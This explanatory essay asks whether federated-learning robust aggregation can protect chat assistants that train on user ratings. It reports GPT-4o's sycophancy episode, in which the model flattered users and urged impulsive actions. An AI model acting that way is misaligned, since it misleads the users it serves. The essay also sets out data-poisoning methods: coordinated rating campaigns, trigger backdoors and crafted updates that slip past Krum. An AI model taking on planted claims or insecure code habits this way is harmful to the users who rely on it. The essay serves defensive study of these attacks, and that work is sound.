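# Coordinated User Feedback and Federated Poisoning: Does Robust Aggregation Protect an Assistant That Learns from Its Users?

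## How federated systems and deployed assistants learn from users

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many people keep on their own devices. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model locally and sends back only the resulting change to the model. A central server merges the changes. Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk. The server cannot monitor what happens on a client's device, so a dishonest client can send back a corrupted change. Researchers have designed many merging methods, together called robust aggregation, that limit the harm a minority of such clients can do.

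Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also learn from their users, but in a different way. Users type prompts, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and sometimes pick the better of two answers. The company that runs the assistant may then train the next version on those records. A group of users who agree on what to reward could try to steer that training. Defences built for federated learning might not stop them, because the two kinds of training work differently.

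### One federated round

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes a round of federated learning. The server sends the current model's parameters, $\theta^t$, to some of its clients. Each of these clients runs stochastic gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting parameters to reduce error) on its own data for a fixed number of passes, and ends up with slightly different parameters, $\theta_i^t$. It sends the difference, $\theta_i^t - \theta^t$, back to the server as its update. The server combines all the updates into one, and the next round starts from the result.

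By default the server combines them with an average weighted by how much data each client holds. In the notation of Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, client $i$ has a dataset $D_i$ and

$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i^t, \qquad w_i = \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_j |D_j|}.$$

The weights add up to one, so this is the same as adding the weighted average of the updates to the old model. If three clients hold 100, 100 and 800 examples, their weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The formula doesn't cap the length of an update, so a client with weight 0.1 can shift the model by any vector by sending ten times that vector. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is harder to manipulate, though Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2021 that the applications then in use still ran the plain average.

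Federated deployments are either cross-device or cross-silo. Cross-device systems have thousands to billions of clients, mostly phones, and use a small fraction of them in each round. Cross-silo systems connect at most about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and use all of them in every round.

### From a rating to a new release

An assistant's operator is the company or body that runs it and decides what to train it on. Users talk to a model that runs on the operator's machines. They may leave a preference label, which is either a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer or a choice between two answers shown side by side. The operator stores the label with the conversation, pools it with other people's, trains on the pool and releases a new version. Users then rate the new version's answers, and those ratings go into the next round of training.

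OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. User ratings can supply one of those signals. OpenAI also collects user feedback before a launch, when it gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and their usage.

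To turn choices into a score, developers need some model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, its reward, and sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The wider the gap in reward between two answers, the more predictable the choice. The chance of choosing the higher-reward answer is 50% when the gap is zero, about 73% when it is one, and about 88% when it is two. Developers fit a reward model, a network that outputs $r$, to the recorded choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to give answers with high $r$, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model it started from. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

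Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model by algebra. For any given reward, the model $\pi^*$ that best trades reward against drift has a known form: $\pi^*(y|x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solve that for $r$, and the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the model $\pi_\theta$ they are tuning:

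$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big], \qquad s_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k|x)}.$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the rewards that the tuned model implies for the preferred and the rejected answer. The loss falls when tuning raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. A pair changes the parameters most while the model's implied ranking contradicts the label, and progressively less once the two match.

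DPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, so it cannot directly use a thumbs-up on a single answer. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad. It raises the probability of good answers relative to the reference model and lowers that of bad ones. It compares each answer's change in probability with a baseline for the model's overall drift from the reference model, and answers already far above or below that baseline have less effect on training.

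Published attack experiments tend to use DPO or KTO because researchers can run them on small open models. OpenAI describes thumbs data as one reward signal among several, so the experimental results do not apply directly to its training.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Ratings can change a released model even without an attack. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, and by 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and the next day began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

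The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had similarly attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

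This is good evidence that thumbs data can reach a released model and alter its behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how much, because several changes shipped together and OpenAI's account includes no comparison without the thumbs signal. The checks before launch are perhaps more worrying. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied instead on a positive trial with users, which measured the same kind of approval that had helped to cause the problem. The pressure also seems to have come from ordinary users in general, so a rule that discards an unusual minority would probably have had nothing to discard.

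### Which operators train on conversations and ratings

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, concluded that all six companies train on their users' chats by default. Amazon's written policies didn't address this, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chat interface. The companies' current pages are more specific about ratings.

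At OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, rating an answer can allow the company to train on a conversation even if the user has opted out of training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out rates an answer, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, chats and feedback can be used to train Google's generative models when the "Keep activity" setting is on. When it is off, they are not used for this unless the user submits feedback, in which case Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of that user's chats. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a setting controls whether ordinary consumer chats are used for training, but rated conversations are handled separately. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it.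 It excludes business customers' data from training by default, but can also use a conversation if the user rates an answer with the thumbs button.

Microsoft trains on consumer Copilot conversations unless the user opts out, and excludes minors, people who are not signed in, organisational accounts and users in several countries. An older announcement, Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, gave aggregated thumbs selections as an example of what its models could learn from. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) set 24 April as the date from which GitHub would train on individual users' inputs to and outputs from its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, unless they opted out. GitHub lists thumbs ratings among the data it may use. Meta uses people's interactions with its assistant for "continuous improvement" and mentions that labels may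 include human ratings, but does not specify whose.

The policies show what the operators permit themselves to do, but they give no figures for how many ratings the operator discards, how many reach a training run, or how much weight those ratings carry. Anyone estimating how much a feedback campaign could affect a commercial assistant has to guess at all three.

### No user ever sends an update

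The federated formula has an index $i$ for the client, but the DPO loss has no variable for the person who supplied the label. It is computed over records, each consisting of a prompt and two answers. The operator holds the text of every record and computes the gradients itself, so users never submit a vector.

Robust aggregation compares a list of vectors, one per participant, to find outliers. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a list, because it shuffles the records and averages gradients over batches that mix many accounts. To get one update per account, the operator would have to group the records by account and compute a gradient on each group.

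Privacy practices make per-account updates harder to build. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with that user's other conversations. Microsoft removes account and device identifiers before training. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to the contractors who review them. An operator that wanted per-account updates would have to group the data by account before removing identifiers, or keep a pseudonym attached afterward. Google lists detecting fraud and abuse among its uses of user data, so it can presumably check accounts before disconnecting the chats.

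An assistant's operator has the advantage of seeing the prompt, the answer and the label in plain text. A federated server receives a long list of numbers and has to infer from their size and direction whether the sender was honest. Google already has people read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. Operators can therefore consider what a training example would teach, which isn't possible on a federated server because the data stays on people's phones.

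The two designs could still be combined. Jiang and colleagues call the pooling of preference data at the developer the "centralization assumption" and want to end it, mainly for privacy and representation. In their federated DPO, each client would train a small set of add-on parameters by running DPO on its own labels, then upload the changes. Training an assistant this way would produce model updates to aggregate, which dishonest clients could forge. Jiang and colleagues note that little work of this kind has been published.

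### Two kinds of attacker

In a gradient-level attack, also known as model poisoning, a participant sends any vector it chooses as its update. Researchers call such a participant Byzantine, a term that also covers malfunctioning machines. In data poisoning, the participant corrupts only training data or labels, and the prescribed computation then produces the update from them.

In a feedback campaign, a group of users or accounts shapes prompts, ratings or preference labels towards a shared aim. By the definitions above, this is a restricted form of data poisoning, since the operator does the computing. In the threat model of *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer. The attacker must therefore get the model to produce the wanted text before rewarding it.

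| | Gradient-level attacker in federated learning | Feedback campaign against an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | The entire update of each compromised client, in every round for which the server picks that client | Prompts, ratings and choices between answers, but neither the wording of the answers nor the gradient |
| Sees | The model's parameters whenever the server picks one of its clients, and the data on compromised devices | The released assistant's answers, but neither its parameters nor other users' labels |
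| Wants | Often lower accuracy on everything; sometimes errors on chosen inputs or on a hidden trigger | Usually something specific, such as a false claim, an insecure coding habit or a slant |

The gradient-level attacker can adapt from round to round. People running a feedback campaign can see whether it has worked only when a new version ships, and OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But unlike a data poisoner in a federated system, they can probe a recent version of the model they are trying to change. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the model answering on a phone is separate from the model in training, so querying the first reveals nothing about the second.

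Academic work on federated attacks has often assumed that the attacker controls a quarter of the clients, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard with a billion installations. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated a realistic ceiling of 0.01% for gradient-level attackers, who have to break into each device, and 0.1% for data poisoners, who do not. Both estimates leave out Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts that one actor runs to look like different people. The researchers assume that production systems guard against these accounts, and argue that a provider facing millions of them should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning.

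An assistant's operator cannot dismiss the problem as easily, because a campaign needs only accounts. Microsoft excludes signed-out users, so each participant must have an account. That requirement does not stop a few thousand real people who each have a genuine account and have agreed in advance which answers to reward.

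## How robust aggregation works and what it assumes

A federated server that averages its updates has no protection against a dishonest client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the same is true of any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A robust rule therefore has to do something else, such as sort the updates, discard some or shrink the large ones.

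### The rules

Suppose $n$ clients each send an update, and up to $f$ of the clients are dishonest. Each update is a list of $d$ numbers, one per model parameter.

For each of the $d$ parameters, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the $n$ values the server received. The output is usually a vector that no client sent. The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately, but the server drops the $\beta$ largest and $\beta$ smallest values and averages the rest. It has to set $\beta$ to at least $f$, so it needs an upper estimate of the number of dishonest clients.

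Krum compares whole updates. As *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines it, the server scores each update by its average squared distance to the $n-f$ closest updates, including the update itself. Krum outputs the update with the lowest score, and Multi-Krum outputs the average of the $m$ updates with the lowest scores.

Norm bounding needs no estimate of $f$. The server chooses a maximum length $\tau$ and multiplies any longer update by $\tau/\|x\|$, which shortens it to $\tau$ without changing its direction. The server then averages all the updates. A dishonest client's update is still included, but it can shift the average by at most $\tau/n$.

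*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) introduces smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). The server computes the covariance matrix of every possible group of $n-f$ updates. The largest eigenvalue of that matrix measures how widely the group spreads along the direction in which it spreads most. The server keeps the group with the smallest such value and outputs its average. Dishonest updates that all pull one way tend to stretch a group in that direction, so the server tends to reject groups containing them. The drawback is the amount of computation. The server must check 15,504 groups when 5 of 20 clients are dishonest, and about 17 trillion when 10 of 100 are. Each check also takes time proportional to $d^3$, which rules out the exact method for a large model.

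### Nine honest updates and one huge one

Take a model with a single parameter. Nine honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. A tenth client sends −100.

| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Average | −9.1 |
| Median | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.975 |
| Norm bounding with a maximum length of 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Krum | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum or SMEA, keeping nine updates | 1.0 |

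The plain average moves the model far in the wrong direction. The median stays at 1.0 because the two middle values are both 1.0. Norm bounding turns −100 into −1.5, so the ten values sum to 7.5 and their average is 0.75. If the dishonest client sends −1,000,000 instead, only the plain average changes.

The client could also send 0.8. Every rule would then treat the client much like an honest one, but the attack would achieve almost nothing in that round. An attacker needs many rounds or many clients to do much damage with small deviations.

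### What the guarantee says

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a definition of robustness that fits most of these rules. Let $f < n/2$. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the group's average. Pick any $n-f$ of the updates and suppose that they are the honest ones. The squared distance between the rule's output and their average must be at most $\kappa$ times their variance. The definition covers every such group because the server doesn't know which one is honest. A smaller $\kappa$ means a better rule.

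The right-hand side contains the variance of the honest updates, so the guarantee weakens as honest clients differ more. In a five-client example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two dishonest ones send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction. If the honest clients had sent 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11, the median under the same attack would have been 0.09.

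The median's error in that example is within its guarantee. The squared error is 0.04 and the variance among honest clients is about 0.027, a ratio of 1.5, while no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 2 for two dishonest clients out of five. For 100 clients, this minimum is about 0.01 with one dishonest client, 0.125 with ten, 2 with forty and 24.5 with forty-nine.

An error in one round matters less than where training ends up. Allouah and colleagues analysed gradient descent in which every honest client sends its exact gradient and the server applies an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule for $T$ rounds. The final model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

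$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\hat\theta)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\left(\kappa G^2 + \frac{L\Delta}{T}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}$ is the honest clients' average loss, $\Delta$ is how far that loss starts above its lowest possible value, and $L$ limits how sharply the gradient can change. The left side is zero when the honest clients' average gradient is zero. $G^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of the honest clients' gradients, which measures heterogeneity, or how much those clients differ. More training rounds shrink the second term but not the first, which quadruples when $G$ doubles.

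The rules differ widely in $\kappa$. Bareilles and colleagues defined the best possible coefficient for each rule and gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after its introduction. By their formulas, with ten dishonest clients out of 100, Krum's coefficient is between about 1.2 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum's is between 0.5 and 2.6 when it keeps 90 updates. The bound for SMEA is about 0.56, and it holds for a stricter version of the definition, which replaces the total variance with the variance along the single direction where it is largest. That can be far smaller than the total in a model with many parameters. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) also use the stricter version in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*.

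Krum's high coefficient can reduce accuracy in practice even when nobody attacks, because one client's update may be far from everyone's average. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, divided unevenly among 1,000 clients. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%.

### What the rules take for granted

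All of these guarantees need an honest majority. If half or more of the clients are dishonest, the server cannot tell which group to follow. The honest majority must also hold among the updates the server combines, which is a stronger condition than a majority among all users. A group that is tiny compared with an assistant's user base could still supply most of the ratings on an obscure subject.

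Honest updates also have to resemble each other. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed the median and the trimmed mean. If a fraction $\alpha$ of $n$ clients is dishonest and each client holds $k$ examples, the error of the trimmed mean is of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. More data per client therefore reduces the attackers' influence, as long as all honest clients sample from the same distribution. Their updates then converge as they collect more data. Clients who want different things from the model will go on sending different updates however much data they have.

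The rules cannot detect when one person controls several clients, so a person who registers 60 of 100 clients controls the median. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) allows the attacker to add fake devices but keeps the attacker's share below half, because a larger share would make manipulation easy. The guarantees therefore depend on a separate check that each participant has only one identity.

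The assumption that matters most for feedback campaigns is probably that harmful updates can be recognized by their lengths, directions and distances from one another, since the rules use nothing else. Fang and colleagues exploited this with updates that pushed the model away from where it would otherwise have gone but were close enough together for Krum to choose one of them. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they raised the error rate of a model trained with Krum from 0.11 to 0.75. This result doesn't contradict the theorems, which describe how error grows or shrinks but leave out constants that can be large.

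*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) describes a quieter attack, in which one of ten clients trained its update to cause a chosen mistake while keeping the model's general performance good. Krum selected that client's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attack succeeded, and the model still performed well.

### The 2021 study of production systems

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that real federated systems needed much less protection than the theory suggested. They simulated training on CIFAR10, handwritten characters (FEMNIST) and shopping records (Purchase). The simulations had 1,000 to 34,000 clients, and the server picked 25 or 50 of them per round. In the data-poisoning attacks, dishonest clients flipped the labels on their own examples and then trained as instructed.

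When 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, accuracy under plain averaging fell from 83.4% to 81.4% on FEMNIST, from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on Purchase. Gradient-level attacks did more damage with a tenth as many clients, cutting accuracy to 73.4%, 82.9% and 76.4% respectively. Under robust rules, most attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, even when 1% of clients were dishonest. Norm bounding did about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean at these levels, and it requires much less computation.

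The two-point drop on FEMNIST is a little uncertain, because a more detailed part of the study puts it at about five points when each attacker trains on 20,000 mislabelled examples, roughly a thousand times what an honest client held. Training on more flipped labels produces a longer and more harmful update. The researchers therefore tried limiting how much data each client could use, and found this defence highly effective on its own. When clients could use up to 100 times the honest average, data poisoning had a negligible effect on plain averaging, even with 10% of clients dishonest. The nearest equivalent for an assistant would be a limit on how many ratings count from one account.

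Much of the protection came from random selection. If 34 of 34,000 clients are dishonest and the server picks 50 per round, about 95% of rounds include no attacker, and in those rounds the honest clients can undo earlier damage. An operator that pools a year of ratings into one training set has no such clean rounds. Many of its batches may still contain no bad records, but every batch is drawn from a pool that does.

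### Lower accuracy or one chosen change

The production study measured untargeted attacks, which are meant to make a model worse at everything. A targeted attack is meant to change what the model does only on particular inputs. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a text model that suggests a certain restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". Researchers also call such attacks backdoors, especially when a hidden trigger sets off the behaviour.

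The members of a feedback campaign usually want a specific change of this kind and have little reason to make the assistant worse at unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. The accuracy figures from 2021 are weak evidence about campaigns, because a model could recommend the wrong restaurant every time and lose no measurable accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves noted that simple label flipping could insert a backdoor despite leading defences, even though the same method had no effect as an untargeted attack on an undefended system.

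They nevertheless chose to study untargeted damage partly because it is hard to notice. A company that has only seen 80% accuracy doesn't know that it could have had 85%. Sun and colleagues argue instead that a general decline is easier to detect than a targeted attack, because the defender seldom knows the attacker's target in advance. Their argument seems stronger for an assistant, since operators routinely test general ability on each release but can't test every claim or product that somebody might want to promote.

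Early results on targeted attacks were fairly encouraging. Sun and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, while an attacker tried to make it read certain writers' sevens as ones. With one attacker in every round, limiting each update to a length of 3 stopped the attack and barely affected ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 failed unless the server also added random noise. Most honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit had to be close to the length of a normal update.

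Norm bounding worked less well on text than on images. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that norm bounding cut a backdoor's success rate on the CIFAR10 image dataset from 90% to 26%. On three tasks built from Reddit comments, the attacks still succeeded about 60% to 70% of the time.

### The 2025 benchmark

Researchers had mostly tested each new defence against a few attacks they chose themselves. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on two image datasets, with two training procedures and two levels of heterogeneity, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Eight of the attacks used crafted updates, mostly to ruin overall accuracy. The other seven tried to cause specific mistakes, some by manipulating only the data and some by altering the update as well.

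The table gives their MNIST averages when clients send gradients every round. "Similar" means every client had the same mix of digits, and "different" means the mix varied between clients.

| Rule | Accuracy under crafted updates: similar data | Different data | Success of targeted attacks: similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 77.7% | 62.5% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 21.1% | 39.3% |
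| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 74.7% | 58.4% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 11.7% | 39.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3% | 46.0% | 11.8% | 44.4% |
| Norm bounding | 82.6% | 61.8% | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 20.1% | 20.4% |

Krum and Multi-Krum held targeted attacks to about 12% success when clients had similar data, but the attacks succeeded three to four times as often when the data differed. Under crafted updates, the median's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 52.3%, compared with about 94% for models trained on the same task without an attack. Norm bounding, which had looked sufficient in 2021, was no better than plain averaging against the targeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues concluded that almost no robust defence existed for clients with differing data.

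These results don't contradict the production study. Every client in the benchmark took part in every round, so attackers were never absent by chance, and the earlier experiments tested nothing like the targeted attacks. The server also has to choose the length limit in norm bounding, and a tighter limit might have done better. Still, the benchmark used small image classifiers, such as a digit classifier, which are very different from a chat assistant. Its 17 defences did not include SMEA.

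Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, propose a way to repair existing rules. The server finds the client update furthest from the extremes, adds several copies of it to the updates it received, and then applies the median or the trimmed mean. The copies reduce the spread of the updates, which makes malicious ones harder to disguise. In tests on six datasets against 12 attacks, this method beat existing robust rules. It still assumes that most clients are honest, and it gives extra weight to a typical update, which could make it harder for an honest minority to influence the model.

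FLTrust, the strongest performer in the table, drops the honest-majority assumption. The server keeps a small, clean dataset and computes a reference update from it. It weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches the reference, gives zero weight to any that point the opposite way, and rescales them all to the reference's length. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues consider this impractical in federated learning, because the server can't know what its clients' data look like and collecting a sample may defeat the purpose of keeping data private. An assistant's operator could try it more easily, because it already holds users' conversations and can pay people to write or check examples.

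## What users can do to a model through prompts and ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel and colleagues, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026) found that someone with only prompts and ratings could change which claims a small model preferred. The change was large on multiple-choice questions and small in most of what the model wrote. The study tested whether users can teach an assistant much that is new. There was reason to doubt this, because a thumbs-up can only reinforce an answer the assistant has already given, and because researchers have often described preference tuning as shallow, meaning that it changes a model's tone or its readiness to refuse but not what it knows.

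### How approval spreads beyond the original prompt

The attacker writes a prompt that sometimes gets an unwanted answer from the model and otherwise gets a harmless one. They send it repeatedly, upvoting the unwanted answer and downvoting the harmless one. The operator later trains on these ratings along with everyone else's. If the attack works, the new model is more likely to give the unwanted answer to people who ask an ordinary question about the same subject.

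The prompt works best when the two answers are about equally likely. Suppose the model gives the unwanted answer with probability $p$. At the start of training, one approval pushes the model towards that answer with a strength proportional to $1-p$, since there is little left to change when $p$ is already close to one. But the attacker has something to approve in only a fraction $p$ of attempts. The expected push per attempt is therefore proportional to

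$$p(1-p).$$

This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.05 when $p$ is 0.05, and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Marking down the harmless answer adds, on average, a second push of the same size.

Prompts can bring current models close to that midpoint. In a conference poster, Hilel and colleagues report that their prompt drew the unwanted answer 68% of the time from the open model Zephyr-7B, 47% from Qwen 2.5, which is also open, and 43% from OpenAI's GPT-5. All three rates put $p(1-p)$ between 0.22 and 0.25. The GPT-5 figure covers only this first step, because the researchers did not train GPT-5 on any ratings.

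The effect of the approval also has to carry over to other prompts. In the stronger version of the attack, the prompt ends with the question ordinary users would ask. Training then makes the unwanted answer more likely after text that contains the question, and some of that change remains when the question appears alone.

### False claims in two-option tests

For the main experiment, the researchers invented an animal called a wag. They trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attack and 1,800 from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They then showed the model pairs of statements about wags and counted how often it gave the false one the higher probability.

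| Who wrote the answers in the 200 poisoned examples | Model prefers the false statement |
|---|---|
| No poisoned examples (before training) | 5% |
| The model, from the basic prompt | 51% |
| The model, from the prompt ending in an ordinary question | 65% |
| The attacker, with direct access to the training data | 97% |

An attacker who cannot write the answers loses some power but keeps a good deal of it. The model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed at around 60%, so an operator who checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

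A model that picked at random would score 50% on this test, so the basic prompt removed the model's strong preference for the harmless statement but gave it little preference for the false one. Even a score of 65% indicates a fairly weak preference.

A second set of experiments used four false news stories, including one about a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500 share index. Hilel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary data and trained 240 models for each combination. With no poisoned data, the models preferred the false story 34% of the time, which the researchers attribute to a small model's tendency to make things up. With 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples, the models preferred it 75% to 87% of the time.

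Ordinary feedback did little to weaken the effect of the poisoned examples. With 10,000 ordinary examples in the training set, the models still preferred the false story 73% of the time. The wording of the 2025 version could mean that this took 1,000 poisoned examples, but the 2026 revision gives a ratio of one poisoned example to a hundred ordinary ones, or about 100 poisoned examples.

But the ordinary examples were unrelated to the news stories. The researchers drew them from UltraFeedback partly because Zephyr-7B had already trained on it, so the ordinary data would change the model as little as possible. In a real pool of feedback, some people would have asked about the S&P 500 and marked down an invented crash. The experiment shows that unrelated feedback doesn't remove the poison's effect, but it didn't test feedback that contradicts the poison. Its result probably applies better to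 obscure subjects, where a campaign might supply nearly all the ratings.

### What the poisoned models wrote

The 2026 revision added tests with open questions, which are mostly what people ask an assistant. GPT-4o graded each answer on whether it repeated the planted claim, which counted for 70% of the score, and whether it showed subtler signs of the claim. Answers about invented entities and false news barely changed until the share of poison was very high. When 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16% of answers counted as poisoned. The poster's figures are 11% for invented entities and 8% for false news, both with large amounts of training data.

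The gap between the two kinds of test is to be expected, because in a two-option test the false statement only has to become more probable than one particular alternative. Suppose training raises its probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and the alternative has a probability of one in twenty thousand. The model would then pick the false statement every time in the two-option test, but would write it in only one out of ten thousand free answers.

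For the open-ended tests, the researchers also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a fifth of its earlier value and made three passes through the data instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing under KTO. This suggests that some of the models behind the multiple-choice figures might not have written usable answers, in which case no operator would have released them. TinyMMLU, also a multiple-choice test, might not have revealed the problem.

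The exception was insecure code, where the attacker rewarded programs that skipped a security check when connecting to a cryptocurrency exchange, which would let an eavesdropper read or alter the traffic. In the revised experiments, the flaw appeared in 60% of answers. The 2025 version had reported that training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, raised the rate from at most 3% to 53% on its own test. It also said that a few hundred poisoned examples were enough, but that training set contained 2,000.

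Code may be easier to poison than news because the change is smaller. The model can write almost the same program as before and alter one setting, whereas a false news story requires a different answer from the first sentence onwards. This is a guess, because the researchers tested only one flaw. If it is right, campaigns that target small, specific habits are more likely to succeed than those that try to spread a false story.

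The training method made a large difference. With DPO, on the same model and data, the two reported success rates were only 11% and 5%. The revised paper's abstract says the effects "persist under both KTO and DPO optimization", which somewhat overstates these results. Hilel and colleagues kept the settings as close as they could but had to adjust some to keep DPO stable, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

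Hilel and colleagues show that preference tuning can carry a claim approved under one prompt into a 7B model's answers to another. None of these experiments targeted a live product, and the work doesn't estimate how many ratings it would take to change a commercial assistant's answers. The researchers acknowledge that commercial operators may already filter out such feedback, and they contacted major providers about the weakness.

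### Why the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share

A few hundred bad ratings may affect a model even when an operator has millions of others. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that, for one type of attack, a few hundred poisoned documents were not drowned out by the rest of the training text. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote normally until it saw the trigger and then produced gibberish.

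The number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training text, predicted whether the attack worked. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

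A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose an operator goes through the data once with learning rate $\eta$, in batches of $B$ records, and let $g_i$ be the direction in which record $i$ pushes the parameters. The total change is approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_i g_i.$$

Each poisoned record adds $\eta g_i/B$ however many clean records there are, because more clean data adds training steps without making the poisoned steps smaller. In a federated average, by contrast, each client's weight in a round shrinks as more clients take part.

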